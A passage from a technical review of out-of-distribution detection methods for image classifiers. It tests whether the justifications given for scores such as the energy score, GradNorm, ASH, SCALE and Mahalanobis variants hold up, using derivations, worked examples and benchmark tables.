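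The proof concerns a density that the formula defines. Ordinary classifier training fits only the class probabilities, so it does not train this density to match that of the training data. Suppose all the logits for an input x increase by the same amount c(x), which may differ between inputs. The softmax probabilities, and therefore the training loss and accuracy, stay the same, but the energy score increases by c(x). An easy way to produce such a shift is to add the same vector v to the last-layer weights of every class, which raises all the logits for an input with features φ by v·φ.

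Suppose a two-class network gives a photograph from its training distribution the logits 5 and 1, and a street sign the logits 3 and 1. The energy scores are 5.02 and 3.13, so the photograph ranks higher. A second network gives the photograph the same logits but gives the sign 6 and 4. The sign's energy score is now 6.13, so the sign ranks higher. Both networks assign the photograph's top class a probability of 0.98 and the sign's top class 0.88, so the classification loss does not distinguish between them.

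Liu and colleagues also argue that training pushes energy down on ID data, which would raise the score. The gradient of the loss raises the logit of the correct label and lowers the others. If we treat an input's logits as free to move, a small step of size η on label y changes the energy score by about

η·(p_y − Σᵢ pᵢ²).

If the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a step on the more likely label raises the score by 0.08η and a step on the other lowers it by 0.72η. If the labels occur at those rates, the average change is zero. The loss therefore raises the score on average only while the network is less confident than the label frequencies justify. Dense training inputs do not strengthen this effect beyond what their labels justify.

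The score could still work for a different reason. It can be split into two parts:

energy score = average logit + average of −log pᵢ over the classes.

The softmax probabilities determine the second part, which is large when the prediction is far from uniform. They don't determine the average logit, but the training procedure may keep it small. Under ordinary gradient descent, the updates to the last-layer weights sum to zero across classes, so the sum of these weights keeps its initial value. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks this sum. Weight decay would also remove the vector v in the example, for a reason unrelated to input density.

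If the average logit is near zero, the energy score measures confidence and keeps growing after the maximum softmax probability has levelled off. The logit pairs (6, −6) and (3, −3) both give a maximum probability that rounds to 1.00, but their energy scores are 6.0 and 3.0. This helps if ID inputs produce stronger activations than OOD inputs in the features that the classes rely on, which has to be tested by experiment.

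The benchmark results fit this modest account better than the density account. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, Liu and colleagues report that replacing the maximum softmax probability with the energy score lowered the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. On textures and house numbers, the energy score had the lower AUROC. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) compared the two scores on six pairs drawn from handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, and found an average AUROC of 0.910 for the energy score and 0.932 for the maximum softmax probability.

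Even if the energy score did align with density, that would be a doubtful reason to use it, because density models trained on photographs can rank images of house numbers above photographs. Liu and colleagues cite that failure as their reason for using a classifier instead. Fine-tuning with OOD examples is different because its penalty acts directly on the energy and so does fix its level.

### GradNorm without the gradients

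Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, proposed a score called GradNorm. It measures how strongly a network's weights would have to respond if the network were pushed towards a uniform prediction for the input:

S(x) = ‖∂KL(u ‖ p(x)) / ∂W‖₁.

Here u is the uniform distribution over the K classes, p(x) is the softmax output, W holds the last-layer weights, and the norm is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. Huang and colleagues expected larger gradients for ID inputs because the model's predictions for them are further from uniform. They presented gradients as useful information that earlier detectors, based on features or outputs, had largely overlooked.

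Their own analysis shows where the number comes from. The derivative for the weight that connects feature j to class i is φⱼ·(pᵢ − 1/K). Adding up the absolute values over all features and classes gives a product:

S(x) = (Σⱼ |φⱼ|) · (Σᵢ |pᵢ − 1/K|).

Suppose the features are 1, 0 and 2, and the two class probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The feature part is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, and the output part is |0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5| = 0.8. GradNorm is their product, 2.4, which can be calculated without computing a gradient. If only one class has a probability above 1/K, the output part is twice the difference between the maximum softmax probability and 1/K. GradNorm is then close to the maximum softmax probability, the standard baseline, multiplied by the size of the features.

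GradNorm's score is the product of a feature part and an output part, and both contribute on ImageNet. In Huang and colleagues' test with four OOD datasets, the average AUROC was 0.747 for the feature part alone, 0.817 for the output part alone and 0.863 for the product. They also found that GradNorm outperforms the KL divergence whose gradient it uses, and took this as evidence for using the gradient space. However, the KL divergence depends only on the output, so replacing GradNorm with it removes the feature norm as well as the gradient. Multiplying the divergence by the feature norm would be a fairer control.

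Igoe and colleagues ran such controls by combining the feature norm with several output scores and by trying other gradient scores. One of these, ExGrad, averages the size of the gradient over labels drawn from the network's own prediction. The table gives average AUROCs for the six pairs of small datasets and for ImageNet against four OOD datasets.

| Score | Small datasets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
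| Maximum softmax probability | 0.932 | 0.792 |
| Energy score | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| Output part of GradNorm | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| GradNorm | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| ExGrad | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| Feature norm × energy score | 0.896 | 0.879 |

On the small datasets, the output part did better without the feature norm. On ImageNet the feature norm helped, and the best score in the table is the feature norm multiplied by the energy score. Using a different norm of the features raised the result to 0.917, but Igoe and colleagues chose that norm on the test data and say the comparison isn't fair. ExGrad's collapse on ImageNet shows that a score doesn't perform well just because it is a gradient. Its output part is low for confident predictions, while the feature norm tends to be high for ID inputs, so the two parts probably offset each other.

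Jinsol Lee and Ghassan AlRegib proposed another explanation in 2020. They supposed that a network lacks the features to represent an unfamiliar input, so it has to change more to learn from it. Igoe and colleagues call this the feature-extraction hypothesis. It predicts larger gradients for OOD inputs, while Huang and colleagues predict larger ones for ID inputs, although both groups use gradients that push the network towards a uniform prediction.

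Igoe and colleagues point out that a network can fit a single input without learning new features, since it only has to change its output at that point. They therefore designed a score, BatchGrad, whose loss also includes one training image from each class, so that the network has to fit the new input while still classifying the training images. Because the earlier layers extract the features, gradients from the whole network should detect OOD inputs better than gradients from the last layer alone if the hypothesis were right.

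Contrary to expectation, BatchGrad performed better with last-layer gradients than with gradients from the whole network, with average AUROCs of 0.925 and 0.787. The whole-network results varied widely between dataset pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.224. Huang and colleagues also found that GradNorm performed better on ImageNet with last-layer gradients, with an AUROC of 0.863 compared with 0.811 for all layers.

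This evidence counts against the hypothesis as an explanation of these scores, but a sum over millions of weights is a crude summary, and deeper gradients might be informative if summarised differently. Igoe and colleagues allow for this possibility and claim only that whatever earlier methods used from the gradients is available more simply. The layer-by-layer gradient check on Glow, described in the section on density models, did detect many OOD images.

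### Why activation shaping works

Djurisic and colleagues had asked why ASH improves detection. The variant ASH-P only prunes the smallest activations, setting them to zero, while ASH-S also multiplies the survivors by exp(r), where

r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the surviving activations).

Suppose an input has activations of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the method keeps the two largest. Then r is 16/12, and the multiplier is 3.8. For activations of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2, r is 16/8 and the multiplier is 7.4. The second input has the same total, but the method amplifies it more because its activations are more even.

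Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, responded with a derivation. They assume that an input's activations are draws from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with negative values replaced by zero, and that these parameters differ between ID and OOD inputs. They prove that if

μ_ID/σ_ID > μ_OOD/σ_OOD,

then, for some range of pruning levels, the surviving activations make up a smaller share of the total on ID inputs than on OOD inputs.

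Suppose the ratio μ/σ is 1 for ID inputs and 0 for OOD inputs, and the top 15% of activations survive. Pruning the rest removes about 65% of the total activation on ID inputs but only 42% on OOD inputs, which lowers the ID energy scores more and brings the two groups closer together. The multiplier exp(r) is about 17 for ID inputs and 5.5 for OOD inputs, which pushes the groups apart. Xu and colleagues conclude that ASH works because of scaling and that pruning harms it. Their method, SCALE, multiplies all the activations by exp(r) and prunes none.

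They supported the Gaussian assumption with a chi-square test, whose average p-value ranged from 0.083 to 0.296 over ImageNet and five OOD datasets. They took p-values above 0.05 as confirmation. But if the activations were Gaussian, the p-values would be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. Averages this low suggest a moderate but systematic departure from the assumption.

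In their ablation, AUROC rose with the pruning level up to the 85th percentile when they only scaled, and fell when they only pruned. ASH, which does both, came out in between. The original ASH results also suggest that scaling matters more, but in those results pruning helped. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Djurisic and colleagues found that pruning alone raised the AUROC of the energy score from 0.862 to 0.890, while ASH-S, which also scales, reached 0.951.

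In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) measured μ/σ on the four main OpenOOD benchmarks. On three of them, the ratio was higher for OOD inputs than for ID inputs, the reverse of the condition that Xu and colleagues need. The ordering of ID and OOD inputs by the share of activation left after pruning was also reversed at most pruning levels. According to the derivation, pruning should then beat scaling on those three benchmarks.

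The AUROCs that Guglielmo and Masana report do not match this prediction either. ASH-P and SCALE had the benefit of tuning on held-out OOD data.

| ID data | Energy score | Pruning only (ASH-P) | Scaling only (SCALE) | Both (ASH-S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.852 | 0.829 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.813 | 0.815 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.875 | 0.880 | 0.903 | 0.905 |
| ImageNet | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.904 | 0.897 |

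Scaling beat pruning on three of the four benchmarks, but the condition under which the derivation predicts this holds on only one. Scaling therefore won on at least two benchmarks where the derivation predicts it would lose. The derivation also implies that one operation helps and the other harms, but both did better than the plain energy score on three benchmarks and worse on CIFAR-10. The cases where both helped do not strictly contradict the derivation, because the tuning may have picked different percentiles for the two methods, and the sign of the predicted effect can change with the percentile. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to reconcile with the derivation.

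The experiments therefore undermine the explanation, because its condition usually fails and performance doesn't correlate with whether the condition holds. Guglielmo and Masana attribute the inconsistent results of ASH and SCALE to the violated condition, but this assumes that the rest of the derivation is correct, which their own table gives little reason to believe.

They also identify a simpler limit on both methods. If a network's last hidden layer can have negative activations, the sum of all activations can be small or negative. If the activations are 3, 2, −1 and −3 and the top two are kept, r is 1/5 and the multiplier is only 1.2. Changing −1 to −4 makes r negative and the multiplier 0.67, which shrinks the activations it is meant to amplify. Many recent image networks have such layers. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the AUROC on ImageNet was 0.724 with the plain energy score,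 0.686 with SCALE and 0.227 with ASH-S. This failure follows from the formula and doesn't depend on the Gaussian model.

### Removing the size of the activations

Guglielmo and Masana's own method, RAS (ranked activation shift), comes from the same analysis but has no comparable derivation. It sorts an input's activations and replaces each with the average activation at the same rank in ID data. If the ID averages are 5, 2 and 1, an input with activations of 1, 9 and 4 becomes 1, 5 and 2. Every input then has the same set of values, and therefore the same feature norm, so inputs differ only in the order of their features.

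RAS raised the AUROC of the energy score in all eight combinations of dataset and network, for example from 0.724 to 0.815 with ViT-B/16. A detector can therefore do well without information about the size of the activations, which GradNorm uses. The two findings are compatible because whether activation size helps depends on the data. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, RAS lowered the AUROC by 3.0 points. On the same pair, but with a different network, Igoe and colleagues found that multiplying by the feature norm raised the AUROC of GradNorm's output part from 0.948 to 0.995.

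Guglielmo and Masana also used RAS to test the reason given for ReAct, an earlier method that caps activations because OOD inputs often produce abnormally high ones. They split RAS into a version that only lowers activations above the ID average for their rank and a version that only raises those below it. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points.

| ID data | Only lowering | Only raising | Full RAS |
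|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +1.53 | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.16 | +0.88 | +1.53 |
| ImageNet-200 | +1.01 | +1.86 | +2.45 |
| ImageNet | +2.01 | +2.17 | +2.86 |

Raising low activations improved out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as much as lowering high ones on ImageNet, and more on ImageNet-200, which should not happen if abnormally high activations were the only cause of poor detection. On CIFAR-10, lowering high activations helped even though the strongest activations of OOD inputs were weaker than those of in-distribution inputs.

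Guglielmo and Masana attribute the improvement mainly to a smaller spread of scores. On ImageNet, RAS reduced the gap between the average ID and OOD energy scores from 4.85 to 4.39. But the standard deviation of the ID scores fell from 4.38 to 3.12, and that of the OOD scores from 2.48 to 1.87. As a result, the gap divided by the combined spread grew from 0.96 to 1.21.

Zhu and colleagues had offered a similar reason for BATS. Clipping a Gaussian feature at one standard deviation on either side of its mean cuts its variance by almost half but distorts it. The effect of such distortion is visible in RAS, where the spread of scores for house numbers against CIFAR-10 also shrank, but the gap between the average scores fell from 3.28 to 1.86, and detection got worse. A smaller spread helps only if the gap shrinks by a smaller proportion than the spread does, which can't be determined from ID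 data alone.

The repaired Mahalanobis score from the previous section scales features to unit length. In Guglielmo and Masana's comparison over five networks, applying RAS before the plain Mahalanobis score gave a lower FPR95 than unit-length scaling every time, by 1.3 points with a Swin transformer and up to 22.9 points on CIFAR-100. Matching the full profile of activations to ID data evidently removes more unhelpful variation than matching only their length.

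### Pulling features towards a class

Many detectors are based on the intuition that in-distribution features lie near a class region. This suggests that detection might improve if each input's features were first moved towards the nearest such region. Wang and Xiao (2026) built a detector to test this in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

The method rescales all features to unit length, so that they lie on a sphere, and chooses some training features of each class as anchors. An input's affinity to a class is a weighted average over the anchors, with nearby anchors counting more. The input's features start at rest and move toward higher affinity according to Hamiltonian dynamics, like a ball rolling downhill without friction. The score is the highest affinity to any class that the features reach along the way.

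This score can never be lower than the affinity at the start. However, an AUROC depends on comparisons between inputs. If an ID input rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while an OOD input rises from 0.5 to 0.8, both have moved closer to a class, and a correctly ordered pair has become a wrongly ordered one. Wang and Xiao show that, apart from ties,

change in AUROC = share of pairs corrected − share of pairs spoiled.

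They also derive what happens under a very small change to the score. Let M be the ID score minus the OOD score for a random pair, and let U be the rate at which the change widens this difference. If η measures the size of the change, then under some smoothness conditions

d(AUROC)/dη at η = 0 equals (density of M at 0) · E[U | M = 0].

Only pairs with almost equal scores can switch order under a tiny change. Suppose attraction greatly widens the score difference for pairs that are already far apart and slightly reduces it for nearly tied pairs. The average difference then grows, but the AUROC falls.

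No such refinement improves detection for every choice of ID and OOD distributions, just as no single score suits every out-distribution. A further theorem shows that a deterministic change to a score lowers the AUROC for some choice of distributions if it reverses or ties even one pair of inputs, and leaves the AUROC unchanged if it preserves the order of all inputs.

With the best of three path lengths, chosen after seeing the test results, attraction raised the AUROC by 0.1 to 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. On ImageNet, it lowered the AUROC by 1.6 points for near-OOD inputs and 3.1 points for far-OOD inputs.

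One possible cause was that many classes pull on the features at once, while the score depends only on the strongest affinity. The other classes might pull the features away from the class with the highest affinity. Wang and Xiao therefore tried a version in which only the class with the highest current affinity pulls. They chose five steps of movement using part of the ImageNet data and kept that setting for the other benchmarks. The table shows the change in AUROC on validation data, in points, relative to no movement.

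| ID data | Many classes pull | Only the winning class pulls |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −5.80 | +1.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.71 | −1.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.12 | −0.42 |
| ImageNet-200 | −1.36 | −0.56 |

The repair worked where they had tuned it but failed on the other three benchmarks, where attraction spoiled more pairs than it corrected in all nine runs. The winning class did not change in any of the 20,205 paths they checked, so a switch to the wrong class cannot explain the losses. The losses occurred because OOD features gained too much from moving towards the class they already resembled most.

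Wang and Xiao tested the formula for small changes separately by nudging features away from their class. For the 5% of pairs with the closest scores, the average change in the score difference had the same sign as the change in AUROC in 14 of 15 runs. The average over all pairs had the wrong sign on all three benchmarks other than ImageNet. The effects were tiny, at most about 0.2 points. The calculation also needs OOD examples, so it can be used to diagnose a refinement but cannot replace a test.

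### A dynamical score that reduces to cosine similarity

Without movement, the detector is a sum of bumps around anchors. Wang and Xiao simplified it in steps to see which parts mattered. If a single centre μ replaces the anchors of each class, and all classes share the same width and weight, the affinity depends only on the distance from the input's unit-length features q to μ. For two vectors of length 1,

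‖q − μ‖² = 2 − 2·cos(q, μ).

The affinity decreases with distance, so it increases with cosine similarity. The simplified score therefore ranks inputs in the same order as their highest cosine similarity to a class centre, and the two scores give identical AUROC and FPR95. CTM, a method from 2023, already uses cosine similarity to class means.

The equivalence is exact only for the simplified score. Wang and Xiao bound the error of replacing anchors with centres, but the bound is too loose to guarantee the order of any pair they examined. They measured how much each simplification changed in practice with a step-by-step comparison on ImageNet validation data.

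| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Anchors, separate widths for each class | 0.732 |
| Anchors, one shared width | 0.871 |
| One centre per class | 0.902 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.902 |
| Cosine similarity, centres from more training examples | 0.912 |
| Cosine similarity combined with maximum softmax probability | 0.920 |

Removing the elaborate parts improved the AUROC by 17 points before Wang and Xiao added anything. The physical analogy led to a usable detector, but the useful part was comparing directions, which requires no dynamics.

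### What an ablation can show

An ablation can refute the explanation for a method's success even though the method still works. If GradNorm's score can be computed without a gradient, its success cannot be due to a special role for gradients, but the unchanged score still detects the same inputs.

If performance drops when researchers remove part of a method, that part contributed, but not necessarily in the way the explanation says. For example, adding the feature norm to GradNorm's output part raises AUROC on ImageNet by almost five points. This gain follows from both Huang and colleagues' explanation, which relies on gradients, and Igoe and colleagues', which does not. An experiment can separate two explanations only if it changes something they disagree about, as in BatchGrad's comparison of the last layer with the whole network.

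The results of ablations also depend on the test data. An experimenter who used only small datasets would conclude that the feature norm harms detection, while one who used only ImageNet would conclude that it helps. An ablation therefore supports an explanation only for the networks and OOD inputs tested.

Disproving the explanation for a detector's success matters in practice even when its benchmark results hold. A hospital that chose the energy score because of its supposed link to density might expect it to flag any scan unlike the training scans. Without that link, the hospital has to test the score on scans like those it expects to receive. Studying a failed explanation can still produce practical advice. For example, SCALE's formula shows that a developer should first check whether the network's last hidden layer can have negative activations, and this check requires no OOD data.

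## Benchmark comparisons of justified and unjustified methods

If better justification leads to better detection, methods with a derivation should outrank methods without one on the same data. The main comparisons were not designed to test this, but they include methods with different degrees of justification, from the Mahalanobis score, which is based on a Gaussian model, to ASH, which has only an intuition behind it.

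### Sixteen pairs of datasets

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers, and tested four detectors on 16 ID-OOD pairs without tuning them on OOD data. Three were existing methods: the maximum softmax probability, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score. The fourth was their own distance score, POD, which averages the squared distances from an input's features to those of a sample of training images in each class, and uses the smallest class average. The table gives the number of pairs on which one detector had a higher AUROC than another.

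| Comparison | All training data | 10% of training data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats maximum softmax probability | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis beats maximum softmax probability | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| Mahalanobis beats POD | 12 | 6 |

The Mahalanobis score is the only one of the four with an explicit statistical model. It won most comparisons with the full training data and lost most with a tenth of it. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the drop to the covariance matrix. For the 512 features of a ResNet-34, this matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 provides only 5,000 images to estimate them. The network also learns worse features from less data, so the covariance may not be the whole reason. The Gaussian derivation is the same with either amount of data, so it cannot explain why the ranking changed.

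They also built two small two-dimensional datasets to show that the ranking can reverse. In one, the OOD points lie far from both the ID points and the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier is most confident about these points, so the maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the other dataset, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, next to a few stray ID points, and the softmax score has an AUROC of 1 while the distance score has 0.325. Both classifiers label every ID test point correctly, so neither failure can be detected from ID accuracy.

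### About forty methods on shared benchmarks

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. No method consistently outperformed the others. The table shows the AUROC of seven post-hoc detectors, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
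|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| Energy score | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| GradNorm | 0.549 | 0.576 | 0.730 | 0.903 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH ranks first of 19 post-hoc methods at detecting near-OOD inputs on ImageNet, but 16th on CIFAR-10. Nearest-neighbour distance ranks first on CIFAR-10 and 15th on ImageNet. Across all 19 methods, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.28. A method's justification is the same on both datasets, so it can explain at most the part of the ranking that stays the same.

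One comparison favours the better-justified method. The relative Mahalanobis score, which approximates a likelihood ratio, beats the plain Mahalanobis score in all four columns, including by almost 22 points on ImageNet near-OOD inputs. Ren and colleagues proposed the relative score for near-OOD inputs.

Outlier exposure is a stronger test because it can be derived from the optimal decision rule for the OOD images used in training. Zhang and colleagues took these images from classes that do not appear in the test sets. With the 200-class ImageNet subset as ID data and the other 800 classes as OOD examples, outlier exposure raised the near-OOD AUROC from the softmax baseline's 0.833 to 0.848, but lowered the far-OOD AUROC from 0.901 to 0.890. On CIFAR-100, its near-OOD AUROC was 0.883, against 0.803 for the baseline. Its far-OOD AUROC was 0.814, below the relative Mahalanobis score's 0.829.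 Zhang and colleagues conclude that OOD examples help mainly when the test inputs resemble them, as one would expect from the derivation.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) found the same limit in a different way. Open-set recognition is a neighbouring field that tests whether a classifier can tell when an image belongs to a class it wasn't trained on, often by withholding some classes of a single dataset from training. Wang and colleagues tested methods from each field on the other's benchmarks. Methods that did well on one field's benchmarks tended to do well on the other's. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, outlier exposure scored close to perfect on the OOD detection benchmarks.

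They then built larger tests that separate semantic shift (new classes, taken from a larger ImageNet collection) from covariate shift (familiar classes with a new appearance, such as corrupted photographs or drawings). Outlier exposure performed poorly on these tests. Distances in feature space suggested that its earlier success came largely from overlap between the training and test OOD images. Wang and colleagues add that it is hard to find a collection of OOD images that covers all the ways inputs can differ from ImageNet.

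The scores that held up best in the comparison, especially the maximum logit, depend on the length of the feature vector. The maximum logit has no theoretical derivation, yet it held up better on the larger tests than a method derived from the optimal rule.

### Neural collapse and the leading families

Perhaps the right justification for a score depends on the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, explore this with neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. In the last phase of training, after a network already classifies its training data almost perfectly, its features often approach a simple arrangement with four properties:

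- The features of each class shrink towards their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
- The last-layer weights for each class point in the same direction as the class mean.
- The classifier therefore picks the class with the nearest mean.

The angle between the class means follows from the second property. With C classes of equal size, the class means measured from the overall mean add up to zero. If each has length 1 and every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c. Setting this to zero gives

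c = −1/(C − 1).

Three classes are therefore 120° apart, ten classes about 96° and 200 classes barely more than 90°.

Neural collapse gives a reason to use CTM, which scores an input by its highest cosine similarity to a class mean. A collapsed ID input has a cosine close to 1 with its own class mean, while an OOD input in a gap between the class directions scores lower. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call such scores nearly optimal in this situation, but that depends on where the OOD features fall. Neural collapse in the training data does not prevent an OOD input's features from pointing towards a class mean, which would also give it a high score.

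They tested about twenty scores on two networks, a VGG-13 convolutional network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned, pretrained vision transformer. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (once with its original classes and once with its broader superclasses). They grouped the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID data in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

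The study ranked the methods within each combination of datasets, training method and metric, then used a Friedman test to check whether their average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. If so, it compared every pair of methods, corrected for the number of comparisons, and reported groups of methods that were all statistically tied with one another. This avoids naming a single winner based on a tiny difference.

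| Network | Near-OOD leaders | Mid- and far-OOD leaders |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM |
| Vision transformer | GradNorm, kernel PCA error | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |

NNGuide combines the classifier's confidence with similarity to nearby training features, and fDBD uses distance to the classifier's decision boundaries. Kernel PCA error measures how badly an input's features fit the main patterns of variation in the training features. GradNorm is among the best-performing methods on the transformer, although its designers' justification for it had not held up.

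Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the VGG-13 was close to neural collapse on Tiny ImageNet, where CTM and NNGuide performed best. On CIFAR-100, its weights matched the class means less closely, and fDBD was also among the top methods. The transformer was further from collapse on every dataset. They conclude that the features a network learns matter more than how sophisticated the score is.

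The explanation is less decisive than it appears, because the VGG-13 was also close to collapse on CIFAR-10, where they credit the energy score and the maximum logit instead. Under complete collapse, the maximum logit is, apart from constants, the length of the feature vector times its highest cosine with a class mean, with features measured from the overall mean. CTM uses only the cosine. Whether CTM or the maximum logit detects better then depends on the length of OOD features, and collapse on ID data does not determine that length.

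The two networks also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison cannot show which difference changed the ranking. In a fairer test, researchers would vary the degree of collapse within one architecture and predict in advance which score will rank first.

### Forty-four ImageNet models sorted by justification

Müller and Hein report averages over 44 ImageNet classifiers, which depend less on any single network. The table gives the mean FPR95 of 15 scores over these classifiers and five OOD datasets. The grouping by justification is this report's own, and several placements are debatable. For example, nearest-neighbour distance has theoretical support for far-OOD inputs, but it also has a simple intuitive motivation. None of these scores has a guarantee on missed OOD inputs.

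| Main justification | Score | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model | Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |
| | Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Gaussian models in a likelihood ratio | Relative Mahalanobis++ | 38.9% |
| | Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Premise about feature geometry | NECO (based on neural collapse) | 46.0% |
| | fDBD | 47.8% |
| | Nearest-neighbour distance | 48.9% |
| Claimed link to input density | Energy score | 53.0% |
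| Intuition or observed success | ViM | 41.9% |
| | GEN | 43.6% |
| | NNGuide | 44.8% |
| | Maximum logit | 49.0% |
| | ReAct with energy score | 51.0% |
| | Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% |
| | ASH-S | 90.7% |

ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines the logits with the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training features. GEN is a generalised entropy of the softmax probabilities.

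The four Gaussian scores are among the best five, which is the clearest sign in these comparisons that justification and performance go together. But Müller and Hein proposed the top two scores themselves, and developed them after studying failures on NINCO, one of the five test sets. Without these two, the Gaussian group's lead disappears, because the relative Mahalanobis score, ViM and the plain Mahalanobis score are within 0.7 points of one another, and ViM has no comparable derivation.

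The differences within groups are also large. Dividing the features by their length lowers the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 by 7.6 points, more than the gap between the plain Mahalanobis score and nearest-neighbour distance. The scores based on intuition span 49 points, mostly because of ASH-S. On average, ASH-S performs close to random scoring, which would have an FPR95 of 95%, and on many of the models it does worse. As explained earlier, its scaling fails if the last hidden layer has negative activations.

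On CIFAR-100, Müller and Hein compared seven methods over eight models. Mahalanobis++, which corrects a fault in the plain Mahalanobis score, again came first, with a mean FPR95 of 44.1%. Nearest-neighbour distance (50.9%) and ViM (51.3%) also beat the plain score (52.5%), so the statistical model gave no advantage over these two methods without the correction.

### How the choice of network changes the ranking

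The average over Müller and Hein's 44 models mostly reflects vision transformers and recent convolutional networks, since only four of the models are ResNets. Zhang and colleagues used the same five OOD datasets, but with a ResNet-50 for their main ImageNet results. The next table compares their network with two other ResNet-50s from Müller and Hein's collection. The accuracy figures are for ImageNet classification. The first column of results gives the AUROC averaged over the five datasets, where higher is better. Lower is better in the other two columns.

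| Score | Zhang and colleagues, 76.2% accuracy: AUROC | Müller and Hein, 80.9% accuracy: FPR95 | Müller and Hein, contrastive training, 78.7% accuracy: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.667 | 49.5% | 95.5% |
| ViM | 0.844 | 53.1% | 72.0% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.825 | 67.8% | 47.0% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.815 | 72.0% | 54.0% |
| Energy score | 0.840 | 95.9% | 47.3% |
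| ReAct | 0.872 | 99.4% | 42.1% |
| ASH | 0.887 | 80.3% | 40.6% |

The Mahalanobis score is the worst of the seven methods on two of the networks and the best on the third. ReAct is second on those two and worst on the third. The metrics and implementations differ between the two papers, but the last two columns come from the same paper, so these differences cannot explain the reversal between them. All three networks have the same architecture, so a difference in training is enough to reverse the ranking.

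The training method can affect OOD detection more than the choice of detection score, even when the method was not designed for OOD detection. On near-OOD inputs for ImageNet, ASH improves on the softmax baseline by 2.2 percentage points of AUROC. Training the network with AugMix, a data augmentation method that blends distorted copies of an image, adds 4.0 points to ASH. Zhang and colleagues report that this combination has the best AUROC in their comparison, 0.822.

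### Flawed test sets and tuning

Some OOD test sets contain ID images. Suppose a share c of the images in an OOD test set really are ID. At the usual threshold, a detector accepts 95% of these, and the benchmark counts each as an error. The measured figure is then

measured FPR95 = (1 − c)·true FPR95 + c·95%.

If a tenth of the images in an OOD test set are ID, a perfect detector gets an FPR95 of 9.5% instead of zero and an AUROC of 0.95 instead of 1. This shrinks real differences between detectors by a tenth but doesn't change their ranking, provided these ID images look like ordinary ones. If they come from a different source, for example with other cameras or image sizes, a detector can score better by recognising that source.

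Müller and Hein note that most of the OOD datasets they used have this fault, so they report results on the cleaned NINCO images separately. On these images, scaling the features lowered the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 by 10.9 points on average, more than the average reduction across all five datasets. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365, a collection of scenes, before using them with CIFAR. They also excluded a resized version of the LSUN scene dataset because obvious image artefacts make detection trivial. Wang and colleagues used that version in their CIFAR-10 tests, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also include it.

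Tuning can favour methods with more adjustable settings. According to Zhang and colleagues, several earlier papers chose their settings on the test data, including those that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis score. *OpenOOD v1.5* uses separate validation images whose classes differ from those of the OOD test images. For ImageNet, however, the validation images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the far-OOD test sets. ASH and ReAct have thresholds to tune on the validation images, while the plain Mahalanobis score has none, so this procedure may help the less justified methods.

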